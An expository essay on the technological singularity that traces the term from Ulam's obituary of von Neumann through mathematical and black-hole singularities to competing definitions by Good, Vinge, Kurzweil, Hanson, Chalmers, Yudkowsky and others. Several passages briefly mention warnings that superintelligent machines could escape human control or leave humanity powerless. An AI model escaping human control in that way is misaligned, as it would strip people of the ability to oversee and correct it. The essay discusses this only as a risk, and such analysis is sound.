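# The technological singularity as a break in human history: what the term means, and what Hawking and Tegmark feared

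## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, driven by technology, after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Most writers attribute it to minds far more capable than human ones, usually machines, but they disagree on how to define the event itself. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, among others, warned that such minds could escape human control.

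The word "singularity" came into this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

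The obituary contains nothing more on the subject. Ulam put other remarks of von Neumann's in quotation marks but not this one, so the phrase may be von Neumann's, Ulam's or a blend of the two. Ulam was also working to a deadline. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter of 30 December 1957 that the first draft was "written in haste" and still uncorrected, with time left for changes. Given that history, the sentence offers little as a theory. Still, both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics. Physicists use "singularity" differently, and later writers on technology drew on both uses, often without saying which they meant.

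### Jumps, poles and essential singularities

A function assigns an output to each input, and the simplest way for it to break is a jump. For example, the step function equals 0 for every negative x and 1 for zero and every positive x. It breaks at zero only because its value is 0 as x approaches from the left and 1 as x approaches from the right. The function never becomes infinite, and it has a value at every x.

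The function 1/x fails at zero in another way. At x = 0.1 it equals 10, at 0.01 it equals 100, and it grows without bound as x shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Mathematicians call such a point a pole.

The essential singularity belongs to complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number is an ordinary number plus a multiple of i, the square root of −1, so these numbers fill a plane instead of a line, and one can approach zero from any direction. Campesato (2020), in the University of Toronto lecture notes *Isolated singularities*, classifies the isolated points where a function is undefined by how the function behaves nearby. If the function stays bounded, the singularity is removable. For example, sin z / z is undefined at zero, but assigning it the value 1 there removes the singularity. If the function's size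 goes to infinity from every direction, the point is a pole. Any other isolated singularity is essential, and the standard example is e^(1/z) at zero, where e is the constant 2.718...

| x | Step function | 1/x | e^(1/x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | −10 | 0.000045 |
| −0.01 | 0 | −100 | about 4 × 10^−44 |
| 0 | 1 | no value | no value |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | about 3 × 10^43 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | about 22,026 |

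As x approaches zero from the right, e^(1/x) grows far faster than 1/x, while from the left it shrinks to zero. If z approaches zero along the multiples of i, the size of e^(1/z) stays at exactly 1 while its value moves around a circle ever faster. According to a theorem of the French mathematician Émile Picard, which Campesato states without proof, a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception, in any disc around an essential singularity, however small. For e^(1/z) the exception is zero. The value 1, for instance, occurs at z = 1/(2πin) for every nonzero whole number n, and those points approach zero as n grows.

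A function grows without bound near a pole, but it follows no trend near an essential singularity, because points arbitrarily close to the singularity give wildly different values. Read technically, Ulam's phrase therefore describes something other than runaway growth, though it is unclear whether he or von Neumann had this in mind. The idea that human affairs could not continue beyond the singularity is a claim about history, and complex analysis does not support it. The function e^(1/z), for example, has an essential singularity at zero but is defined everywhere else, so it continues beyond that point.

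A page later, Ulam used another term from the same branch of mathematics. He wrote that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function from the region where it is known into a larger one. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War proved right, but he also thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately after the war, and it did not come.

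### A smooth curve that runs out

A function of time can also reach a point where it has no value without first having a gap or a corner. *Blow-up* (2026), a set of NYU course notes on differential equations, works through the example of a quantity x whose growth rate equals its square, dx/dt = x². If x starts at 1/3, the solution is x = 1/(3 − t).

The quantity takes 1.5 units of time to double from 1/3 to 2/3, then 0.75 units to double again, then 0.375. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into three units of time. The quantity is 10 at t = 2.9 and 100 at t = 2.99, and it has no value at t = 3. In ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt is proportional to x and every doubling takes equally long, so the quantity becomes enormous but stays finite at all times.

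The curve is perfectly smooth at every moment before t = 3, with no jump. The step function jumps but never becomes infinite. So a curve can have either a singularity or a jump without the other. Anyone who calls the technological singularity a discontinuity has to say what exactly breaks, because a curve can bend upwards, even towards infinity, without jumping.

The formula still gives numbers after t = 3, such as −1 at t = 4, but the solution ends at t = 3. The later numbers don't describe the original quantity, which started above zero and can only rise, because a square is never negative. Whether a quantity blows up also depends on where it starts. One that follows the same rule from −1/2 rises towards zero for ever and never blows up. NYU teaches students to read blow-up in a physical problem as a fault in the model. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must have stopped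 describing it accurately some time before the blow-up.

### The singularity and the horizon of a black hole

In physics, singularities arise in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime (space and time taken together). A gravitational singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), there is no generally agreed strict definition, but by the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular if some path through it stops after a finite length and no larger spacetime exists into which the path could continue. An observer on such a path would "run out of world" after a finite time by their own watch. A singularity is not an object at a location, because a location requires the geometry that has broken down.

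Physicists disagree about whether singularities are real features of the universe or failures of the theory. In most other fields, they treat an infinity as a sign that a theory is being used outside the range where it works. Nobody believes that the pull of a real particle becomes infinite at zero distance, though Newton's formula for a point particle gives that answer. Many hope that a quantum theory of gravity will remove the singularities of general relativity in the same way, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes serious problems with this hope. Others accept singularities as a surprising but consistent feature of the universe. If a singularity in physics is a point where a theory stops working, then a "singularity" in history might be only a point where somebody's model of history stops working.

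For decades physicists could also dismiss these breakdowns as products of idealised mathematics. In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder described a star collapsing until its matter reached infinite density, but they assumed a perfectly spherical star, and many colleagues expected that a realistic one would behave differently. According to the University of Southampton's *Singularity Theorems*, the British mathematician Roger Penrose showed in 1965 that singularities arise in gravitational collapse regardless of symmetry, and Stephen Hawking then applied the method to cosmology. Their theorems, including a joint one of 1970, show that some paths must end if certain reasonable premises hold, notably that energy is never negative.

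Penrose received half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that general relativity robustly predicts black holes. Landsman (2022), in *Penrose's 1965 singularity theorem*, points out that the theorem itself is much narrower. It proves that if there is a trapped surface, one so deep in a gravitational field that even outgoing light bends back inwards, then some path of light ends. It does not establish what lies at the end of that path, and it does not involve event horizons.

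The event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, the region from which nothing, not even light, can escape. For a non-rotating black hole with the Sun's mass, it lies about three kilometres from the centre. The singularity is inside the horizon and, in a sense, in the future of anyone who crosses it. The University of Richmond's *Frequently Asked Questions About Black Holes* explains that within the horizon the distance to the centre behaves as time does elsewhere, so a traveller there can no more avoid the singularity than avoid moving forward in time.

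In *Into a Black Hole*, an undated lecture given in Chile, Hawking compared crossing a black hole's horizon to going over Niagara Falls in a canoe. Above the edge a strong paddler can still get away, but past it there is no way back. The difference in gravitational pull between feet and head kills a falling person. Near a black hole of a few solar masses, that difference would tear the traveller apart before the horizon. The horizon of a black hole of a million solar masses is so much farther out that the traveller would reach it without difficulty and notice nothing particular. Someone watching from far away would see the traveller slow down, redden and fade just outside the horizon without ever crossing it.

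The traveller could not detect the horizon with any instrument either. The horizon separates events whose light will eventually escape from events whose light never will. Its position depends on the entire future, including what falls into the hole tomorrow, so local measurements cannot locate it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Later writers borrowed this feature when they used the horizon as an image for a limit to foresight.

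Physicists long confused horizons with singularities. Karl Schwarzschild published the first exact description of the spacetime around a star in 1916. In its original coordinates, the description breaks down at the distance now known as the horizon, which Schwarzschild called a "discontinuity". Landsman reports that until the early 1960s physicists generally thought there was a real singularity there. The problem was in the coordinates, much as longitude has no value at the North Pole although the place itself is normal. Wolfgang Rindler introduced the term "event horizon" only in 1956, and David Finkelstein gave the modern interpretation of Schwarzschild's boundary in 1958, the year Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appeared. Ulam therefore probably did not have a black hole in mind, and the comparison entered discussions of technology later.

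### Superintelligence, uploads and the people who warned

In Ulam's sentence, the cause is accelerating technology in general. Later writers focused on minds, and several terms recur in their work. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, whether it is a machine, an enhanced human or a copy of a human mind. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving the design of AI systems, so that each generation helps to build a better one. If that process quickly produced superintelligence, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a phrase the British mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965.

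Two further routes start from people. Intelligence amplification makes human minds more capable through biology, implants or software, without building separate machine minds. An upload, which nobody has yet made, would be a working copy of a particular person's mind, built from a detailed brain scan and run on a computer.

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. Besides his work on singularities, he discovered that black holes should slowly leak particles, and his popular books made him one of the best-known scientists in the world. Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, and wrote *Life 3.0* (2017), a book about the long-term future of AI.

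As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there, which is recursive self-improvement with people still involved. No publicly available system far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, but some heads of technology companies say the singularity has begun. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no jump and never reaches infinity, so if Altman is right that progress is exponential, any break must be in something other than the curve itself.

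## How different thinkers define the technological singularity

I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Robin Hanson and David Chalmers all wrote about a coming transition of this kind, and later writers often cite them together, but they defined it differently. Good, Vinge and Chalmers started from minds that surpass human ones, while Kurzweil and Hanson started from the pace of change. One of them could therefore call an event a singularity when another would not.

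### Minds that surpass human ones

The oldest of these definitions comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), although it does not contain the word "singularity". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

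Good sets a strict standard, because the machine must far outperform people at everything. A system that outdid every mathematician and programmer but negotiated badly would not qualify. The standard is also stricter than his reasoning requires, since a machine that beat people only at designing machines could start the process. Good's definition does not specify a growth rate or timescale, or mention unpredictability.

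Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He still wanted people to build it, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early (the sentence is reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his quotations). He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

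Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, introduced the word. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In that piece, he argued that people would create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the transition that would follow to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This image refers to the singularity itself, although later writers associate Vinge with the event horizon.

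In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The superhuman intelligence could be a computer that is "awake", a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a person linked very closely to a computer, or a human with a biologically improved brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

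Vinge quoted von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity" but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it technology would only pile up riches that society never properly absorbed. Later in the same essay, he called an "intellectual runaway" the essence. But superhumanity could exist without a runaway if a mind slightly above the human level went decades without producing a better one. Vinge could treat the two as one because he saw no reason why superhuman minds would not create even more intelligent ones, in even less time.

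In a remark that Elon University reproduces, Vinge described his vision of the singularity as "very narrow". He said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to imagine that they would soon make smarter ones, and that would be the end of the human era. He called this arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

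Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is different in quality. To illustrate the distinction, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might never produce one human insight even after a thousand years' worth of thought.

The philosopher Chalmers separated speed from intelligence more sharply. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines three thresholds. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In these terms, an intelligence explosion is the climb from AI+ to AI++ by Good's mechanism. For this purpose Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so his machines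 need not be "awake".

A speed explosion is a separate process, in which computers design ever faster computers. Suppose that each doubling of computer speed takes two years of design work, as the designers experience it, and that computers now do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the designers think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The curve x = 1/(3 − t) similarly doubles infinitely many times between t = 0 and t = 3. The laws of physics would end the process before speed became infinite.

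Chalmers sorted the existing uses of "singularity." In a loose sense, it means ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers himself used a moderate sense, which he thought was perhaps the core one. In this sense, it means an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion or any infinity. The explosion need not be sudden. When Chalmers argued that AI++ would follow "soon after" AI+, he meant within decades. He quoted Good's definition without the condition that the machine be docile, and discussed separately how to reach a good outcome.

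### The pace of change and the growth of the economy

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". The definition appears in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his popular book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Kurzweil described the singularity as a period, so it does not happen at a single moment. He wrote that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite. He estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes in technical approach, doubles every decade. Ten doublings would make change in 2100 about a thousand times (1,024) as fast as in 2000. In his view, history would appear to rupture only to people who had not enhanced their minds. Sam Altman, who said in 2026 that the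 singularity had begun, used the word in roughly Kurzweil's sense, since he too saw no tipping point.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil put more weight on the merger of humans with machines, which was already part of his 2005 account. He expects people to extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity", he wrote. He thus defined the Singularity as an event that expands human minds, rather than as a period of rapid technological change, as he had in 2005. He dated it to around 2045 in both books.

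Kurzweil expects that in 2029 AI will be indistinguishable from a human in text conversations held under strict rules. He thinks such a system would already surpass the best humans in most fields, but he places the singularity some sixteen years later, in 2045. *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, quotes his 2005 explanation that earlier advances in computing do not count as the singularity because they fall short of "a profound expansion of our intelligence".

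Vinge described the singularity as the end of the human era, whereas Kurzweil expects people to become the superhuman minds. In 2005 he insisted that the resulting civilisation would remain human even though most of its intelligence would not be biological. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend the change with our present intelligence, but he treats this limit as temporary because he expects us to enhance that intelligence quickly enough to adapt.

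In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson, an economist, described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends, with uneven and dizzyingly rapid change thereafter". This definition sets no minimum level of intelligence that anyone has to reach. He expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but later said that the published opening was too bold and that his last draft had said only that such a break "may" come. He thought the break would need a remarkable enabling technology, and that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher, would do nicely".

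Machines no smarter than people could have this effect because there could soon be a great many of them. In Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence, manufacturers can produce more machines to meet demand, whereas new human workers have to grow up first. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the model in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He wrote that it produces economic growth at least ten times as fast as today's, even without assuming that technology improves faster as the economy grows.

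Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, describes the singularity as a switch between two modes of growth. In the slow mode, the limit on rates of return is human impatience, meaning how strongly people prefer money now to money later. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment.

If a singularity is a departure from earlier growth trends, it can happen more than once. The blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes Hanson's list of perhaps five eras, marked in turn by the growth of the universe, brains, the hunting economy, the farming economy and the industrial economy. Every era before the present one ended in a sudden switch to growth 60 to 250 times as fast. Sandberg notes that Hanson's model is the only one in his review with several past singularities. Good's and Vinge's definitions would exclude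 the industrial revolution, because no mind surpassed the human range during it.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". In a 2007 essay on the institute's blog, he divided the ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

He called Kurzweil's school "accelerating change." Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, so people who judge by the recent past will expect too little change. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

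Vinge's school of thought is called the event horizon. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and the school's core claim is that minds that improve on those brains will make a future that differs in kind from the present and is far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable". To know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move, one would have to play chess at its level. Likewise, one would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

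Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements in all, but at 1.1 each round is larger than the last. The strong claim is also that intelligence then surges to superintelligence before it hits physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth exponential curve. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the related community Less Wrong mostly uses "singularity" in this sense.

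The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology brings superhuman minds sooner, and such minds would both make the future strange and be able to improve themselves. The strong claims, however, conflict. A forecaster who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's exponential trend in computing past the first superhuman AI must deny that the future is absolutely unpredictable. The forecaster must also deny that progress departs from the old trend once the designers think at the speed of transistors. The strong claims about the event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, because predicting a rapid ascent to superintelligence means predicting what superhuman minds will do.

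In a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg reviews, the shape of the disputed growth curve depends on who does the research. Moravec assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge. If a constant number of people do all the research, knowledge grows by the same amount each year and computer speed follows e^t. This is ordinary exponential growth, like Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips. If computers also do research, speed follows 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which goes to infinity at t = 0.

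| Time t | People do the research | People and computers do it |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0068 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 9.5 |

Someone who fitted an exponential to the early data would forecast well for a long time and then go badly wrong, without seeing any jump in the curve beforehand. Moravec considered his assumption about speed far too optimistic, but under milder versions of it the curve still reached infinity in finite time.

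In 2005, Kurzweil argued that self-improving machines would keep progress on its established trend after unaided humans could no longer sustain it. Sandberg found a weakness in the equations behind this argument, which assume that the resources for computing grow at a steady exponential rate, regardless of how much people know. If knowledge also increased those resources, the equations would reach infinity in finite time, as Moravec's do. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out such growth because infinite information seemed unlikely to him. That is a good reason to think the steeper curve must eventually fail, but progress could still follow it for years first.

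Yudkowsky's division classifies claims better than people, since neither Vinge nor Kurzweil held his school's strong claim without qualification. Vinge gave a range of dates and described minds after the singularity that could copy and merge parts of themselves. Kurzweil wrote of an event horizon that was difficult to look beyond, "although not impossible". Hanson fits none of the schools well. He extrapolates from past growth, but the growth he describes was steady for long stretches, with abrupt changes of rate between them.

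### Nine meanings in circulation

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and named some of the people who use each.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Flake |
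| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation appears, for example when posthumans or AI succeed humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
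| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

Sandberg considers the major groupings to be accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These match Yudkowsky's schools. Many writers combine several meanings, as Sandberg says Vinge's 1993 essay does. A broad definition can cover most of those in the table. For example, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe an "event or phase" that radically changes human civilisation.

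Some less common definitions reverse what most people expect. One places the singularity at an inflexion point, when progress is fastest, after which it slows. D. J. LePoire fitted S-shaped curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint in 1925, so by this definition the singularity in physics happened a century ago. Yudkowsky objected that the inflexion point is only a definition, with no argument for why that moment would matter or what would follow from it.

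Hardly anyone defends the idea of the singularity as infinite progress, although the mathematical term most readily suggests that meaning. Sandberg complains that people therefore assume every version of the singularity involves an infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That objection does not apply to Kurzweil and Chalmers, who explicitly define the singularity without infinities, or to Good, Vinge and Hanson, whose definitions do not mention them.

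Even people who pick the same row of the table can mean different events. Sandberg points out that a singularity might be local, with a sudden rise in the capability of one system or small group, or a broad change in the whole economy. It might also unfold on the timescale of computers or of history. Two people who both expect an intelligence explosion may therefore be picturing a single laboratory over a few days or the entire world over many decades.

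### Testing the definitions on three imagined futures

Real forecasts tend to bundle superhuman minds, rapid growth and unpredictability together, so it helps to imagine futures in which they come apart.

In one possible future, human engineers improve machines by a steady amount each year until the machines far surpass people in every kind of intellectual work. Governments forbid the machines to design their successors, nobody merges with them, and the world economy grows at its usual rate, so nothing accelerates. Sandberg calls a similar case a linear takeover, because machine intelligence rises in a straight line past a constant human level.

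In another, a new manufacturing technology doubles the world economy every month, while every mind remains human in quality and speed. In the last, a laboratory announces when its systems will start designing their successors and how capable each generation will be. An intelligence explosion follows, and the forecast proves correct.

| Author | Superhuman AI with ordinary growth | Explosive growth with human minds | Intelligence explosion, correctly forecast |
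|---|---|---|---|
| Good (intelligence explosion) | No, though the machines are ultraintelligent | No | Yes |
| Vinge | Yes, if superhumanity is enough | No | Yes, but the name may no longer fit |
| Kurzweil | No | Yes by the 2005 wording, no by that of 2024 | Only if people merge with the machines |
| Hanson | No | Yes | Only if growth departs from its trend |
| Chalmers | No | No, except in the loose sense | Yes, once it reaches AI++ |

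The three authors whose definitions start from minds differ on whether superhuman AI with ordinary growth would be a singularity. It would be one under Vinge's statement that superhumanity is the essence of the singularity, but not under his other statement, which describes an intellectual runaway. Good's ultraintelligent machine would exist, but without the explosion that he thought would "unquestionably" follow. The case would also lack the recursive design that Chalmers describes. He allowed for this possibility by arguing only that superintelligence would come in the absence of "defeaters", such as a decision to prevent it.

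Only Hanson would clearly call explosive growth with human minds a singularity. Vinge would see in it the glut of riches that he contrasted with a true singularity. This assumes that minds keep their normal speed, since he would call a human-like mind that ran a thousand times faster weakly superhuman. Kurzweil's 2005 sentence about rapid pace and deep impact fits this future exactly, but his 2024 definition does not, because nobody's intelligence has grown. He also doubted that unenhanced humans could keep up with such a pace.

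If a laboratory correctly forecast the singularity, the event would still count as one for Good, Chalmers and Hanson. Kurzweil published a date himself, so a correct forecast would fit his account too. For Vinge, it depends on what the laboratory foresaw. He gave a range of years, so his account allows for a forecast of the timing, or even of how capable each generation of machines would be. If the laboratory had also predicted what the superhuman minds would do, the event he described would still have happened, but it would not have been "completely unknowable", and he would have lost his reason for calling it a singularity.

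## What exactly would be discontinuous

Despite disagreements like these, *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, wrote the later paper for policymakers. His list is a useful start, but he uses "discontinuity" for several breaks that need not happen together.

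### Eden's three features

Eden uses "acceleration" to mean a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Depending on the author, this may be intelligence, economic output or the number of computations per second that a dollar buys. Other authors count milestones. In Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, vertebrates, mammals, primates and humans appear at ever shorter intervals.

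Eden describes superintelligence as so far above the human level that IQ tests no longer measure it. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in 70 billion would score above 200, so a score of 1,000 would mean nothing. Eden adds that a graph of average IQ might show a radical discontinuity once superintelligence existed. But a measure can fail while the thing it measures changes smoothly, as when an oven keeps warming at the same rate after its thermometer has reached the top of its scale.

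The discontinuity would be a turning point in human history that may last a few hours or several decades. Eden claims that the singularity metaphor comes from black holes rather than mathematics. At the centre of a black hole, density and the curvature of spacetime become infinite, "or rather meaningless", as IQ would for a superintelligence. He also compares the singularity to the event horizon, both as a limit to foresight and as a point of no return.

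This account of the image fits Vinge, who in 1983 compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. Yudkowsky (2007) called Vinge's event-horizon thesis the original meaning of the term. The account doesn't fit Ulam's sentence about an "essential singularity", which Eden himself treats as the canonical definition but which probably had nothing to do with black holes. The picture of a curve going to infinity is older. According to Eden and colleagues, in 1909 the American writer Henry Adams drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line, and calculated that it would reach the line by about 2025.

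In that earlier volume, the editors required only acceleration and discontinuity to count an essay as being about a singularity. Eden later explained that they had taken superintelligence to be implied. His claim about all careful accounts is still too strong, because he lists Hanson among the main authors on the subject, and Hanson's singularity does not require a mind smarter than a human's. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden counts as a critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special discontinuity on a cosmic scale.

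### Thorstad's version

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes his structure from the same volume and makes it more exact. He describes a singularity hypothesis as a claim with three parts: a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that the accelerated growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He examines and rejects the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents.

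Whether growth accelerates depends on how one measures it. Absolute growth is the amount added in each period, while relative growth is the percentage added. If a machine's intelligence rises from 1 unit to 2 and then to 4, its absolute growth accelerates, from 1 unit per period to 2, but its relative growth stays at 100%. Exponential growth like this accelerates only in the absolute sense, whereas hyperbolic growth accelerates in both.

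Exponential growth can be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would need twenty years. Thorstad notes that most authors therefore assume faster growth, usually hyperbolic.

He describes the discontinuity in terms of what would happen to people. Artificial systems might be able to upload every living human if all went well, or could make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will" if all went badly. On this account, the break is in human life rather than in the growth of machine intelligence, so a perfectly smooth rise in machine intelligence would be enough to cause it. But uploading, extinction and impotence are very different fates. People could lose control of events, for example, without anybody dying.

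### Machine minds or enhanced humans

Eden's three features don't specify whose intelligence would grow. In one scenario, machines become superintelligent within about four decades and, without precautions, become one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, called intelligence amplification, people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves. Its advocates expect it to end disease, ageing and hunger. Eden sees the two scenarios as competitors in a race, and uses the philosopher David Pearce's question "Will our successors be our descendants?" to describe what is at stake.

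Eden blames the shared name for "endless confusion" that obscured the debate and helped to undermine its legitimacy. Someone who reads both Hawking's warning and Kurzweil's hopes may think that experts disagree about a single event, when each could be right about a different one. Showing that people will never merge with computers also does not answer a warning about machines. Eden complains that *The Guardian* mixed up the two scenarios, and that the technology magazine *Ars Technica* did the same in an article meant to debunk myths about AI. He also blames films such as *The Terminator*, because critics attacked their plots instead of the arguments.

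The distinction between the scenarios is sound, but it is less helpful to call one usually dystopian and the other usually utopian, as Eden does. He warns that a superintelligence might be lethally indifferent to ordinary people whether it was artificial or posthuman. The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2020) describes a similar disagreement about enhancement, in which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears an escape from human nature and the philosopher Nick Bostrom welcomes it. Uploads also blur the line between the scenarios, since they would be human in origin but run as software.

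### Five kinds of break

Both Eden and Thorstad put several possible breaks under one word. There are at least five, and each could happen without the others.

A measured curve breaks when the recorded quantity leaves its previous path, for example by jumping, changing its growth rate sharply or growing towards infinity. Suppose a government announces that it will double the pace of road-building in five years, and then does so. The graph of total road length bends sharply on that date, even though everyone expected the change, the same government is still in charge and nobody has died as a result.

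Prediction breaks when people can no longer foresee things they used to foresee. For example, a parliament that has always published its timetable a year ahead might start drawing each day's business by lot. It would still govern and pass the same laws at the same rate, but nobody could say what it would debate next week. This kind of break is relative to the forecaster, because one group may have planned an event that astonishes another.

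Control breaks when people lose the power to steer or reverse events. If a foreign governor took over a country, kept every policy in place and announced each decision in advance, its people would lose control of their affairs even though their statistics and forecasts stayed the same. Simon argues that humans cannot reason about what lies beyond a singularity because they would no longer be in charge, but people can lose control of events and still be able to predict them. A prisoner has almost no control over the next day yet can predict it nearly to the minute, because somebody else sets the timetable.

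The existence of persons breaks when particular people cease to exist. This happens all the time, and history continues. Everyone who was alive in 1880, for example, has died. Writers on the singularity are concerned with a great many people ceasing to exist at once. Such an event might not even be visible. Suppose everyone's brain is scanned and destroyed one night, and the uploads go to work the next morning. If an upload is a new person rather than the original, every human being has died, yet output, elections and forecasts could continue as before.

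The last break concerns who carries history on. According to Simon's *History Begins in the Future* (2018), Enlightenment thinkers saw history as the development of a single subject, such as humanity or reason, that kept its identity through every stage. History in this sense breaks if nobody is left, or if the beings who continue it are no longer human. This could happen gradually, without anyone dying early or losing control, and without a sudden jump in any trend. For example, parents might modify their children slightly in each generation, following a plan that everyone knew and accepted, until no humans remained after a thousand years.

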